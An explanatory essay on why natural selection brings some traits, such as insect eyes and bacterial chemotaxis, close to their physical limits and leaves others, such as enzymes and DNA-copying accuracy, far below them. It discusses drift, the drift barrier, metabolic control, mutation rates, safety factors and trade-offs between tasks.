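# When natural selection drives traits to physical performance limits

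## Physical limits and natural selection

Natural selection is the process by which inherited differences in survival and reproduction change a population over generations. It has produced eyes that form images, enzymes that speed up chemical reactions and nerves that carry signals. Physics limits how well anything, living or manufactured, can do these tasks. Physicists can often calculate the limit, and biologists can then measure how close the eye, enzyme or nerve comes to it.

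Traits differ greatly in how close they come to their physical limits. Bialek (2024), in *Ambitions for theory in the physics of life*, gives several examples of traits near the limit. Human vision on a dark night can register single photons, the smallest units of light. Insect eyes in bright daylight come close to the diffraction limit, the blur that the wave nature of light imposes on every lens. Bacteria follow chemical gradients so reliably that they must be counting every molecule that arrives at their surface.

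Other traits fall far short of their physical limits. Enzymes of secondary metabolism, which work outside the cell's core energy-handling chemistry, are on average about 30 times less efficient than enzymes of central metabolism, according to *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features*. Both groups have much the same physical limit, so the average secondary enzyme must be at least about 30 times less efficient than physics allows. The fastest nerve impulses travel at about 100 metres per second, roughly a million times slower than an electrical signal in a cable.

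Natural selection has brought some traits almost to their physical limits and left others far below them. This is partly because of how selection works, and especially how weak it can be.

### Selection and chance

Natural selection requires individuals to differ in ways that their offspring tend to inherit. New heritable differences arise by mutation, a change in the DNA that parents pass on. For example, a mutation may create a gene variant that slightly widens an insect's lenses. The variant tends to spread if its carriers leave more offspring than other insects do. Fitness is expected reproductive success relative to others in the population. It averages over luck, such as whether a bird eats a sharp-eyed insect on the insect's first day of flight.

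The selection coefficient, written s, is the relative fitness advantage of one genetic variant over another. If s = 0.01, carriers leave on average 101 offspring for every 100 that non-carriers leave. This advantage compounds, so in a population large enough for luck to average out, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation. At s = 0.01, a variant that starts in one individual in a thousand reaches half the population after about 700 generations.

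Real populations are finite, so chance effects do not average out. Casillas and Barbadilla (2017), in *Molecular Population Genetics*, define genetic drift as the random sampling of gametes (eggs and sperm) in each generation, which makes the frequencies of variants fluctuate and eliminates some of them. Drift is most likely to eliminate a mutation when it is new, because only one individual carries it. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* puts the chance of loss in the first generation at about 37% for a mutation with a small advantage, as long as the mutation does not make the population much larger.

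*The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* gives the standard formula for the chance u that a single new copy eventually takes over a population containing N copies of the gene:

u(s) = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

When N times s is large, the denominator is close to 1 and u is about 2s for small advantages. A mutation that improves fitness by 1% therefore has only a 2% chance of taking over, so it has to arise about fifty times, on average, before it does.

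When N times s is small, the formula gives almost exactly 1/N, the same chance as for a mutation with no effect. In a population with 20,000 gene copies, a mutation with an advantage of one part in a million is about 2% more likely to take over than a neutral one, so selection has practically no effect on it. With 16 million copies, it is 32 times as likely to take over as a neutral one.

Drift is stronger than expected from a head count when populations crash and recover, or when a few individuals produce most of the young. Geneticists therefore usually take N to be the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of an idealised population in which chance changes gene frequencies as much as it does in the real one. According to Casillas and Barbadilla, drift dominates when Ne × s is below 1, and selection decides the fate of mutations when it is above 1.

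Lewin and Eyre‐Walker (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes*, estimated effective population size (Ne) for 120 species from their genetic diversity and mutation rates. The median was 61,000 for mammals and 16 million for protists, which are mostly single-celled. Lewin and Eyre‐Walker also quote earlier figures of about 20,000 for humans and more than 400 million for the cholera bacterium. Census size is a poor guide to Ne, because a tenfold larger census population went with an Ne only 1.23 times larger.

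On these numbers, selection in humans can't act effectively on advantages smaller than about one part in 20,000, while in the cholera bacterium it can still act on advantages thousands of times smaller. The drift barrier is the level of performance beyond which further improvements add too little fitness to prevail over chance. Two lineages under the same physical limits and the same selection could still reach different levels of performance. Lynch and Menor (2025), in *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection*, found this in simulated asexual populations with a fixed best value for a trait. When mutations changed the trait more often in one direction than in the other, the average settled away from the best value, by an amount that depended on population size.

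### Three meanings of "optimal"

Writers on evolution use "optimal" in at least three senses, and a trait can be optimal in one and poor in another.

The fitness maximum is the trait value whose bearers are expected to have the most offspring, counting every effect of the trait on their lives.

The constrained optimum is the best performance an organism can achieve with its existing materials, limited resources and other tasks. Performance is how well a trait does a stated task, measured in physical terms such as angular resolution, reaction rate or bits per second.

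The physical limit is the best performance that the laws of physics allow for a given task, size, time and energy supply. It does not depend on what the organism is made of or how it grows, so an engineer who could use any material would face the same limit.

If an enzyme already makes its product as fast as the cell can use it, a faster version would bring no extra offspring and might take more resources to build. The enzyme is then at its fitness maximum, even if physics would permit a reaction a thousand times faster, so its slowness would not be evidence that selection had failed.

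### Barlow's insect eye

For an insect's compound eye, the whole calculation fits on half a page. The eye has many small lenses on a curved surface, each supplying roughly one pixel of the image. In 1952, the physiologist Horace Barlow asked how wide each lens should be for the eye to see as sharply as possible. *Optimization principles, revisited* (Bialek, 2026) presents the argument in its simplest form, for a spherical head of radius R covered with lenses of width d.

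Two kinds of blur limit the image. The first comes from the angle between neighbouring lenses, which is about d/R radians (one radian is about 57 degrees). The eye cannot separate details finer than this angle, so narrower lenses are better. The second comes from diffraction. A lens of width d smears light of wavelength λ over an angle of about λ/d, which is smaller for wider lenses.

As d grows, the geometric blur rises and the diffraction blur falls. The best compromise lies where they are equal:

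d/R = λ/d, which gives d* = √(λR)

Minimizing the sum of the two blurs gives the same width, as does minimizing the sum of their squares. For green light (λ = 0.5 micrometres) and a head of radius 1 millimetre, the best width is √(0.5 × 1000), or about 22 micrometres. Each blur is then about 1.3 degrees. If the lenses were half as wide, the geometric blur would drop to 0.64 degrees but the diffraction blur would double to 2.6 degrees. Lenses twice as wide would reverse the two figures.

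The sum of the blurs changes slowly near its minimum. A lens whose width is off by a factor of two increases the sum by 25%, while a 10% error increases it by only about half a percent. Selection on the last few micrometres must therefore be very weak, and no one should expect measured and calculated widths to match exactly.

Barlow tested the formula on insect species with heads of different sizes, using specimens from the natural history museum in Cambridge. Bialek recounts that lens width rose with the square root of head radius. This is a demanding test because simpler accounts of growth predict something else. The formula requires lenses to be twice as wide on a head with four times the radius. If lenses grew in proportion to the head, they would be four times as wide, and if development fixed their size, their width would not change.

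The physicist Richard Feynman repeated the argument in his introductory lectures a decade later and compared its prediction with a single species of bee. Bialek describes the agreement as about 10%, but the commentary *Section 36–4 The compound (insect) eye* (2024) shows that this figure depends a good deal on the inputs. Feynman guessed that the eye had a radius of 3 millimetres, took a wavelength of 0.4 micrometres and predicted a lens diameter of 35 micrometres. This is 17% above the textbook value of 30 micrometres and 9% above a later measurement of 32. But the measured radius of the bee's eye is 1.22 millimetres. With that radius, a wavelength of 0.5 micrometres and the usual correction for a round lens, the predicted diameter is 27 micrometres, about 15% below the later measurement.

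The formula gives roughly the right size for the bee, but the agreement to within 10% is partly luck. Barlow's comparison is stronger evidence, because a missing constant in the formula would multiply the prediction for every species by the same factor and leave the square-root relation intact.

### What a claim about limits takes for granted

Barlow's calculation assumes plenty of light and a fairly steady view. Without them the best lens is a different one.

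Light arrives as separate photons at random moments, so a receptor that catches n photons on average can judge brightness only to within a fraction of about 1/√n. The error is 1% with 10,000 photons and 10% with 100. At dusk, an eye with fewer, larger pixels gives a coarser but more reliable picture. An eye suited to daylight can severely limit when an animal forages. Warrant, Kelber and colleagues describe a bee that stops foraging for the day by early dusk because its small compound eyes capture too little light.

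Fast flight matters because receptors take time to respond. If a receptor sums light over 10 milliseconds while the insect turns at 200 degrees per second, the image smears across 2 degrees. This is more than the 1.3 degrees in the example above, so finer pixels would add little. Bialek concludes that large, slow insects flying in the midday sun should reach the diffraction limit and others should not, and he judges this prediction broadly correct.

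Measurements of real eyes fit this pattern. At Barlow's optimum, the lens width multiplied by the angle between neighbouring lenses equals about one wavelength, or 0.5 in units of micrometres and radians. The product is about 0.3 in the sharpest part of the eye of the sand wasp *Bembix*, which hovers in bright sunshine as it hunts. In insects active at twilight it can reach 2 or even 4. A twilight insect's eye would score poorly on a test of sharpness, but it may be close to the best available for seeing in the dark.

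Whether an eye is at a physical limit depends as much on the designs considered as on the task. Barlow's formula gives the best compound eye, but physics permits other designs. A single lens 1 millimetre wide would have a diffraction blur of 0.03 degrees, about 45 times finer than the 1.3 degrees of the best compound eye on a head of 1 millimetre radius, provided that its receptors were small enough to use the detail. An insect could therefore be at the constrained optimum for a compound eye, and at a fitness maximum in the sense that no slight change to its lenses would bring more offspring, while its eye resolved detail dozens of times more coarsely than physics allows for that width.

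An evolutionary prediction should also account for energy use. Bialek notes that the receptors that count single photons are among the most metabolically active cells in the human body. Biologists may be able to estimate how much energy these cells use, but he thinks no one yet knows how to weigh that against the benefit of seeing on darker nights. Researchers can therefore show that a trait is close to a physical limit without being able to show that evolutionary theory predicted it.

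In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin raised a more basic doubt, that a feature that looks well suited to some function may have arisen for another reason. Their example was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the curved surfaces between the arches and the dome. Artists filled them beautifully with biblical scenes, but the building had them because the dome needed support. Bialek treats this as a caution and responds with a stricter standard of proof. Anyone who proposes that organisms maximise some quantity should define it mathematically, work out why it cannot be arbitrarily large, measure it, and derive predictions that other experiments can check. The task should also be hard, because if almost any random arrangement of parts would do nearly as well as the best, a high score is weak evidence of selection. The insect eye does well by this standard, since Barlow's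 formula has no adjustable constants and measurements of the museum specimens could have contradicted it.

### Four conditions for reaching a limit

Four conditions might distinguish traits that come close to a physical limit from those that do not. These are hypotheses, and none follows from the theory of selection alone.

1. Performance strongly and directly affects reproduction, so that even small improvements carry a selection coefficient well above 1/Ne.
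2. Selection pursues one objective, so that a gain at the stated task does not cost the organism offspring through some other task.
3. The trait is noise-limited, meaning that random fluctuations in the signal bound its performance, and not materials-limited, meaning that the substances the organism can make and assemble bound it, although diffraction in the insect eye belongs neatly to neither class.
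4. Small steps lead to the optimum, so that a series of slight changes, each at least as good as the one before, connects the ancestral form to the best one.

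## How strongly performance must affect reproduction

The first of the four conditions has two parts: performance must affect reproduction strongly, and it must do so directly.

Strength is the percentage change in fitness that follows a 1% change in performance. This number is the trait's fitness share, C. For a small improvement, the selection coefficient is

s ≈ C × (proportional improvement in performance)

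An enzyme that works 1% better gives its carriers an advantage of 0.5% if C is 0.5, but only 0.001% if C is 0.001.

Directness depends on the steps between the trait and the number of offspring. A better enzyme speeds up its reaction pathway, which lets the organism grow faster and breed more. By the chain rule, the enzyme's fitness share is the product of the shares at each step. Suppose a 1% better enzyme speeds up its pathway by 0.1%, a 1% faster pathway speeds up growth by 0.2%, and 1% faster growth adds 0.5% to the number of offspring. The fitness share is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.01.

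A trait acts directly when few steps lie between it and reproduction. Long chains of steps usually mean weak selection, because other parts of the organism also influence the outcome of each step, and a 1% change at one step usually changes the next by less than 1%. A step can also amplify a change. If a predator and its prey run at nearly the same speed, 1% more speed could change the odds of escape by much more than 1%.

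*Evolutionary pressures on microbial metabolic strategies in the chemostat* derives the selection coefficient for a change in the amount of an enzyme in microbes in steady culture. It depends on the flux control coefficient, the relative change in the rate at which the cell makes new material for a given relative change in the enzyme. A coefficient of 0.1 means that a cell with 10% more enzyme makes new material 1% faster. The selection coefficient also depends on the enzyme's share of the cell's total enzyme, because extra copies use resources that could have gone into other enzymes. An enzyme that does more work per molecule doesn't need those extra resources, so its control coefficient alone measures the benefit of the improvement.

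### Why the share shrinks as a component improves

A faster enzyme helps only while the rest of its pathway can keep up. Metabolic control theory, which Henrik Kacser and James Burns set out in 1973, describes this mathematically. In a simple chain of reactions, the flux J (the amount of material passing through per second) depends on the activity a of one enzyme as

J = J_max × a / (a + Q)

Here J_max is the flux that an infinitely fast version of the enzyme would allow, and Q is the activity at which the flux reaches half of J_max. The value of Q depends on all the other steps. Differentiating gives the control coefficient:

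C = Q / (a + Q)

An enzyme whose activity equals Q has a coefficient of 0.5. At nine times Q the coefficient is 0.1, and at 99 times Q it is 0.01. By then the enzyme is no longer the bottleneck, and improving it further increases the flux very little.

If every enzyme in a network became 1% faster, the flux would rise by 1%, so the control coefficients of all the enzymes add up to 1. *Formalizing the law of diminishing returns in metabolic networks* points out that the average in a network of n enzymes is therefore 1/n. It also shows that each enzyme alone gives diminishing returns whatever the layout of the network, at least when each reaction turns one molecule into one other molecule.

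According to *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations*, a mutation that speeds up one enzyme in a strictly serial pathway shifts some control over the flux from that enzyme to the others. (With two enzymes in parallel, speeding up one reduces the control of the other.) Evolution could therefore keep improving a pathway by speeding up each bottleneck in turn. Returns diminish for the pathway as a whole only when something outside it, such as the food supply, limits the flux.

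### Bacteria competing for lactose

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* uses two main proteins to feed on lactose, the sugar in milk. A permease carries lactose into the cell, and the lactase β-galactosidase splits it. In *Fitness as a function of β-galactosidase activity in Escherichia coli*, Dean, Dykhuizen and Hartl (1986) measured how growth depends on the lactase.

The researchers grew pairs of strains together in chemostats, vessels that take in fresh medium and lose old culture at a constant rate. Lactose was the scarce nutrient. One strain in each pair was resistant to a virus, and this resistance served as a label. Twice a day they sampled the culture and counted the colonies that grew with and without the virus. The logarithm of the ratio between the strains changes linearly over time, and its slope gives the selection coefficient. Swapping the label between strains showed that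 resistance itself had no detectable effect.

The table combines these results with earlier growth measurements on *E. coli* strains that relied on a different, much weaker lactase.

| Lactase activity (% of normal) | Growth rate (% of normal) |
|---|---|
| 136 | 100.6 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 75 | 98.9 |
| 5.3 | 94.6 |
| 1.1 | 79.8 |
| 0.67 (weaker lactase) | 56.3 |
| 0.32 (weaker lactase) | 46.3 |
| 0.16 (weaker lactase) | 23.8 |
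| 0.12 (weaker lactase) | 22.5 |

Bacteria with about a twentieth of the normal lactase activity grow at almost 95% of the normal rate. From the fitted curve, Dean and colleagues calculated that activity 1% above normal would raise fitness by 0.000036, and activity 10% above normal would raise it by 0.000326. Dividing the first gain by 1% gives a fitness share of about 0.0036 for normal lactase. The share would be about 0.26 in a cell with 1% of the normal activity.

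The figure of 0.0036 is probably too low. The curve's shape depends mostly on enzymes with less than 6% of normal activity, which provide little information about its slope near 100%. The variant with 36% more activity grew 0.6% faster, which implies a share of about 0.02, and the variant with 25% less activity implies nearly 0.04. These estimates are rough too, since neither variant's activity on lactose differed significantly from normal. A year later, Dykhuizen, Dean and Hartl (1987) estimated the share at 0.018 in *Metabolic flux and fitness*.

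Dykhuizen and colleagues also measured the permease, whose share was 0.551. A 1% improvement in the permease would therefore help about 30 times as much as the same improvement in the lactase, although both proteins work in the same pathway. They predicted that selection in the wild would act less effectively on variants of the lactase gene than on those of the permease gene. In a later comparison of 20 natural isolates, the permease gene did show the strongest signature of selection against change.

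The first condition may not be enough on its own. The permease has a large effect on fitness, but it is less efficient than Dykhuizen and colleagues expected, and they considered forces that might favour an intermediate level of activity. Strong selection on growth does not guarantee a near-perfect component if more of its activity also does harm.

### When chance overrides an improvement

How large a fitness share must be depends on population size. Most animals are diploid, meaning each individual carries two copies of nearly every gene, so a population of Ne individuals holds 2Ne copies. The earlier formula for the chance that a new mutation takes over therefore applies with 2Ne in place of N, where s is the advantage from carrying one copy. A mutation with s = 1/(2Ne) is 2.3 times as likely as a neutral one to take over, and a mutation that does the same amount of harm is about 0.3 times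 as likely. This value of s is a common rough threshold, but the influence of selection relative to chance changes gradually around it. *Evolutionary Population Genetics* (2021) draws the line at 4Ne × s = 1, and concludes that a substantial fraction of mutations fall below it in all but the species with the largest Ne.

If an enzyme has a fitness share of 0.001, a mutation that makes it 1% better has s = 0.00001. In a population with Ne = 10,000, this is below the threshold of 0.00005. The mutation is only 21% more likely to take over than a neutral one, and a mutation that makes the enzyme 1% worse is only 19% less likely. Because harmful mutations usually arise more often than helpful ones, selection this weak can't maintain the improvement. With Ne = 100 million, the same improvement is 4,000 times as likely as a neutral mutation to take over, and the equally harmful mutation has practically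 no chance.

Hartl, Dykhuizen and Dean (1985) combined this threshold with diminishing returns. As selection for more flux improves an enzyme, each further improvement adds less to fitness, until a typical one adds only about 1/(4Ne). Selection thus brings the enzyme to a point where many small changes in its activity are nearly neutral.

The formula for C shows where this happens. When activity is far above Q, a 1% improvement is worth about 0.01 × Q/a. Setting this equal to 1/(4Ne) gives

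a = 0.04 × Ne × Q

With Ne = 10,000, selection on 1% improvements fades when the enzyme's activity is about 400 times Q. With Ne = 100 million, it fades at 4 million times Q, unless a physical limit or an added disadvantage stops improvement first. The flux is above 99.7% of its maximum in both cases. Two species could therefore have almost equally fast pathways even though their enzymes' activities differ by a factor of 10,000.

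Hartl and colleagues list several complications, including changing environments, branched pathways and enzymes with more than one function. Applying their theory to *E. coli* also requires care. Liu and Zhang (2021), in *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, give this species an Ne of 400 million. Bacteria carry one copy of most genes, so their threshold is roughly 1/Ne, or 0.0000000025. Dean and colleagues thought selection on lactase might be 10 or even 100 times weaker in nature than in the chemostat, because wild bacteria have other foods. Even if selection were a hundredth of the lowest chemostat estimate, the advantage from a 1% improvement would be more than 100 times the threshold.

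Drift alone therefore doesn't explain why *E. coli* lacks a better lactase. Lactose may matter even less in nature than the researchers assumed, a better enzyme may have drawbacks, or the necessary mutations may be rare.

Laboratory tests of neutrality are far too coarse to settle this. In a later survey, Dean, Dykhuizen and Hartl found no detectable fitness effect in 21 of 25 lactase variants, but they could not detect a selection coefficient below about 0.4% per generation, which is more than a million times the threshold for *E. coli*. The same caution applies to the finding in *Functional effects of PGI allozymes in Escherichia coli* (Dykhuizen and Hartl, 1983) that natural variants of another metabolic enzyme were neutral or nearly so when glucose was scarce.

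### The drift barrier and mutation rates

The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch has applied similar reasoning to how accurately cells copy their DNA. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection should favour more accurate copying. The drift-barrier hypothesis is that accuracy improves until the benefit of any further improvement is too small for selection to overcome random genetic drift.

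Suppose that each new genome carries U harmful mutations on average, and that a variant of a repair enzyme lowers U by a fraction λ. In an asexual species, the variant's descendants stay free of the mutations it prevents, and its advantage is about λU. In a sexual species the advantage is smaller. A variant that raises the mutation rate soon becomes separated from most of the damage it causes, because reproduction shuffles the chromosomes. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* reports Lynch's estimate that selection against such a variant roughly equals the cost of one generation's extra mutations. If each harmful mutation lowers fitness by h, the advantage of greater accuracy is about λ × U × h. Progress should stall when this falls to about 1/Ne:

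U ≈ 1 / (λ × h × Ne)

With λ = 0.1 and h = 0.01, the barrier lies at about 0.1 harmful mutations per genome when Ne is 10,000, and at 0.001 when Ne is a million. The hypothesis therefore predicts lower mutation rates in larger populations.

The broad pattern fits, since species with larger Ne have lower mutation rates. According to *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features*, these rates span a 1,000-fold range, from about one mutation per 100 billion DNA sites per generation in some microbes to one per 100 million in large multicellular species. Lynch and Menor describe the rate as falling with the 0.76 power of population size, so a tenfold larger population goes with a rate nearly six times lower.

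Part of this relation could be an artefact. Researchers usually estimate Ne by dividing a species' genetic diversity by its mutation rate, so an overestimate of the rate produces an underestimate of Ne. *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life* (Sung, Ackerman and colleagues, 2016) provides a partial check using a different class of mutation, the insertion or deletion of short stretches of DNA. The rate of these mutations was also inversely related to Ne in 14 species.

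All these organisms copy DNA with broadly similar machinery, so if chemistry set the error rate, they should make errors at about the same rate. Since some microbes have error rates 1,000 times lower than those of large animals, the animals' rates must be well above the biochemical minimum. The comparison can't show how close the most accurate microbes are to that minimum. However, *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* describes bacteria that lost one of their main repair systems and quickly evolved lower mutation rates by other routes, which suggests that bacteria could also copy DNA more accurately than they normally do.

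Comparisons within an organism also support the idea that selection improves a trait further when the trait affects reproduction more strongly and directly. Enzymes that copy only short patches of DNA are generally less accurate than those that copy the whole genome. They copy less DNA in each generation, so a given improvement in their accuracy prevents fewer mutations. Similarly, mutations accumulate about ten times more slowly in the cells that produce human sperm than in neurons, according to *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026). Only mutations in the line of cells that leads to sperm or eggs can pass to children, so accuracy there affects fitness more directly. Other differences between the cell types could contribute, but the comparison shows that neurons do not have the lowest mutation rate possible with a human genome.

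### Biased mutations and mutations of small effect

In 2020, Lynch extended the idea to cellular traits in general in *The evolutionary scaling of cellular traits imposed by the drift barrier*. He asked how much a trait should differ between species that face the same selection and differ only in Ne.

A simple model shows why the answer depends on mutation. Imagine that many sites in the genome influence a trait, and that each site can be in a better or a worse state, with a fitness difference s between them. In a haploid population of N individuals (one copy of each gene), with free recombination between sites, the long-run fraction of sites in the better state is

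f = βe^(2Ns) / (1 + βe^(2Ns))

where β is the rate of mutation from worse to better divided by the rate from better to worse. If harmful changes are ten times as frequent, β is 0.1. Mutation alone would then leave 9% of sites in the better state. Selection raises the figure to 42% when N × s is 1, and to 98% when N × s is 3.

Mutation holds a trait back even when it is unbiased (β = 1). Half the sites would then be in the better state without selection, and with selection, larger populations would still do better than smaller ones. As a trait improves, there are fewer sites that mutation could improve and more that it could damage, so most new mutations become harmful.

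The sizes of the mutations' effects determine the range of population sizes over which a trait improves. If every site had the same selection coefficient, s, the trait would go from poor to nearly perfect over a narrow range of population sizes and then level off. *Modeling the growth of organisms validates a general relation* (2018) gives typical effective population sizes (Ne) from about 10,000 in vertebrates to between 1 and 10 billion in many bacteria. If a trait depends on mutations whose effects are spread between one part in 10,000 and one part in a billion, each increase in Ne brings more of them under selection, so the trait improves gradually across the whole range. If every mutation's effect were outside this range, population size would make little difference.

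Diminishing returns also arise in models without a metabolic pathway. Lynch and Menor used a bell-shaped fitness curve, which flattens towards the top. When mutation was unbiased, the best value lay in the middle of the possible range and enough sites were involved, the typical distance from the best value was inversely proportional to the square root of N × s, so a population had to be 100 times larger to come ten times closer. Hartl and Taubes obtained the same relation from a different model. The average trait depended especially strongly on population size when the best value lay at or beyond the edge of what mutation could produce, as is likely for a trait that selection pushes towards a physical limit.

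Evidence that this extends to other traits is less direct. Using data on nearly 1,000 species, Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes (2022) found in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* that maximum growth rates decline with size among eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus). The decline did not match the physical models they considered, and they proposed that slightly harmful mutations accumulate in larger species because those species have smaller effective populations. Large organisms differ from small ones in many other ways, so this correlation is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. *Half a Century of Controversy* adds that DNA sequences that regulate genes have stayed similar among rodents, which have relatively large effective populations, but have decayed in primates.

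### Rival explanations of the mutation-rate pattern

Checking and repairing DNA takes time and energy, so a cell that does less of it might grow faster. Under this account, the mutation rate is the best compromise between accuracy and growth, and selection would resist a change in either direction. The drift-barrier hypothesis implies instead that selection still favours lower rates but is too weak to produce them.

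Liu and Zhang tested the two accounts in yeast. They started 96 lines from one strain and repeatedly restarted each line from a single cell. This kept Ne at about 10, so selection had very little effect. They had also removed a repair gene, which made mutations accumulate faster. After an average of about 1,500 generations, they put the gene back and measured the mutation rates of the surviving lines they could still test.

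If the original strain had been at the drift barrier, random mutations should nearly always have raised its mutation rate. Of 44 lines, 19 had significantly higher rates and 13 had significantly lower ones, including ten with rates at least 50% lower. Mutation rates also varied far less among seven natural strains than they would have without selection, and statistical tests suggested that selection had prevented both decreases and increases.

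Liu and Zhang then estimated the barrier for nine species. The table lists five of them, with the observed number of mutations per generation in the functional part of the genome.

| Species | Ne | Estimated barrier | Observed | Observed ÷ barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 400 million | 0.0000004 | 0.00083 | 2,100 |
| Baker's yeast | 10 million | 0.0000005 | 0.0017 | 3,400 |
| Fruit fly | 1 million | 0.0015 | 0.19 | 130 |
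| Mouse | 100,000 | 0.015 | 0.70 | 47 |
| Human | 10,000 | 0.15 | 2.9 | 19 |

A defender of the drift-barrier hypothesis can reply that it predicts the slope of the relation with Ne better than the absolute level. The level depends on how much a typical mutation changes accuracy and how often mutations reduce it, and biologists know little about either. If most available improvements were tiny, the barrier would be higher than these estimates.

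This reply is less convincing for yeast, where large improvements were evidently possible. Deleting a single gene, *PSP2*, reduced the mutation rate by 42%. In an asexual line, preventing that many mutations could increase fitness by up to 0.0007 if all of them were harmful. That is 7,000 times 1/Ne, so selection would have removed the gene despite drift unless the gene also did something useful. *PSP2* does help yeast recycle its own components and survive starvation. Deleting it also slowed growth in a medium similar to the one in which the mutation rate fell. The yeast evidence therefore suggests that greater accuracy reduces fitness in other ways, although the experiment did not measure that reduction directly.

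The relation between mutation rate and Ne could also arise if copying DNA more accurately lowers fitness in other ways. Liu and Zhang suggest that mice need fewer cell divisions than humans to produce sperm and eggs, and so may lose less fitness per generation for a given accuracy. Mice also have a larger Ne than humans. If other species follow the same pattern, mutation rates would fall as Ne rises even if drift were unimportant.

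Another proposal is that selection sometimes favours high mutation rates because they supply useful mutations. In a long-running experiment with *E. coli*, six of twelve populations evolved higher rates, and these six adapted faster than the others. This mechanism works poorly in sexual species, where the useful mutation is soon separated from the gene variant that raised the mutation rate. It also can't easily explain a rate that stays high for millions of years, since the benefit varies with the environment.

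Animal mutation rates pose a different problem for the drift barrier. De Manuel and colleagues collected recent measurements and found that nearly all animals have between one and ten mutations per billion sites per generation, although their generation times differ by a factor of 1,000. It is unclear whether differences in effective population size (Ne) explain the remaining variation among mammals, or even among vertebrates.

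*Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate* offers one possible answer that keeps the role of drift. In this model, by de Manuel and colleagues, some mutator variants add mutations per year of life rather than per generation. Long-lived species tend to have small effective population sizes (Ne), which weakens selection against such a variant. But in these species the variant also causes more mutations before its carrier reproduces, which strengthens selection. The two effects could nearly cancel and leave similar mutation rates in long-lived and short-lived animals.

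Life history can't be the whole explanation either. *High and Highly Variable Spontaneous Mutation Rates in Daphnia* compared three populations of one water flea species and found that their mutation rates differed even though their body sizes, egg numbers and ages at maturity were similar.

Under all the competing accounts, most species copy DNA less accurately than biochemistry allows. In yeast, this seems to be because the drawbacks of greater accuracy outweigh its benefits. Across life as a whole, drift remains a plausible part of the explanation. A mutation rate above its physical minimum therefore does not by itself show that a species has reached its drift barrier.

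### Safety factors

Some traits seem to have more capacity than the organism needs. Engineers and biologists call the ratio of a structure's strength to its expected load the safety factor. Published estimates for animal skeletons range from about 1.6 to more than 5. When a single failure can kill, selection can favor more strength than the average load requires.

Suppose that the heaviest load in an animal's lifetime has an average of m, and that the chance of it exceeding a bone's strength K is e^(−K/m). A break is fatal, and each extra unit of strength equal to m costs a fraction c of fitness, because a heavier bone takes more food to build and carry. The strength that gives the highest fitness is approximately

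K = m × ln(1/c)

With c = 1%, the best bone is 4.6 times as strong as the average heaviest load requires, and 1% of animals still break it. With c = 5%, the factor is 3. If c were 1% but a break reduced fitness by only a tenth, the factor would be 2.3. Margins that look wasteful in daily life can therefore be close to the fitness maximum. The best margin is wider when loads vary more, and biologists have found such a pattern in limpet shells.

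For rare events, the chain rule includes another factor, the event's frequency. If one animal in 1,000 faces an attack in which a 1% faster start adds one percentage point to its chance of survival, the faster start has an average advantage of one part in 100,000. That is below the threshold at Ne = 10,000 and far above it at Ne = 100 million. A drought that comes once in 100 generations and kills an extra 10% of those without a protective trait gives the trait an average advantage of about 0.001, which is above the threshold even in the smaller population.

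How researchers measure performance can affect whether they detect selection on it. In films of Indian Ocean reef fishes, body shape poorly predicted average swimming speed. But the fish met no predators while being filmed, and top speed may matter only during escapes, so this result is not good evidence that selection on speed is weak. The horns of a Taiwanese rhinoceros beetle are tested more often, because males fight with them over mates. Longer horns help males win these fights and also suffer the most damage, so selection has pushed the horns closer to their breaking point.

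## Selection for one objective or for several

The second of the four conditions for reaching a physical limit is that selection favors one objective, with no conflict like the one in rhinoceros beetles between winning fights and keeping the horn intact. Writers sometimes state this condition as "a single measurable objective", which combines two claims, that there is only one objective and that it can be measured.

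The claim that selection pushes one quantity is trivially true if that quantity is fitness, because every trait evolves under its total effect on fitness. The claim is informative only when the quantity is performance at a stated task.

How well a trait evolves does not depend on whether researchers can measure the quantity under selection. Twilight insects had eyes suited to dim light long before anyone could count photons. But if nobody can measure the right quantity, a trait may be at its optimum without anyone being able to recognise it.

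### Compromises between two tasks

A finch's beak can't be the best possible tool for both cracking seeds and picking out insects. Suppose five beak shapes gave the following results (the numbers are invented).

| Beak shape | Seeds cracked per hour | Insects caught per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 |
| B | 85 | 45 |
| C | 60 | 75 |
| D | 50 | 40 |
| E | 10 | 90 |

Shape D is worse than B at both tasks, so selection would remove it wherever both foods help the bird. *Evolutionary Tradeoffs between Economy and Effectiveness in Biological Homeostasis Systems* calls such a trait "dominated" and defines the Pareto front as the set that remains after every dominated trait is removed. Here the front consists of A, B, C and E. Replacing any of these with a shape that is better at one task would make the bird worse at the other.

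Biologists can find the front without knowing how much each task contributes to fitness, as long as doing better at either task increases fitness. They need to know how much each contributes to predict which point selection will favor. Shape A feeds the bird best if an insect is worth a fifth as much as a seed, B if it is worth half as much, C if the two are worth the same, and E if an insect is worth four seeds. *Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells* explains that the best point depends on the niche.

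Shape C cracks 60% as many seeds as the seed specialist and catches 83% as many insects as the insect specialist, but no available beak would do better overall where the two foods are equally valuable. How much a compromise loses at each task depends on how quickly performance declines away from the specialist's design. If it declines with the square of the distance and reaches zero at the other specialist's design, a trait halfway between them keeps 75% of the best performance at both tasks. A second objective therefore can't explain a thousandfold shortfall unless the two tasks require very different designs and performance collapses between them.

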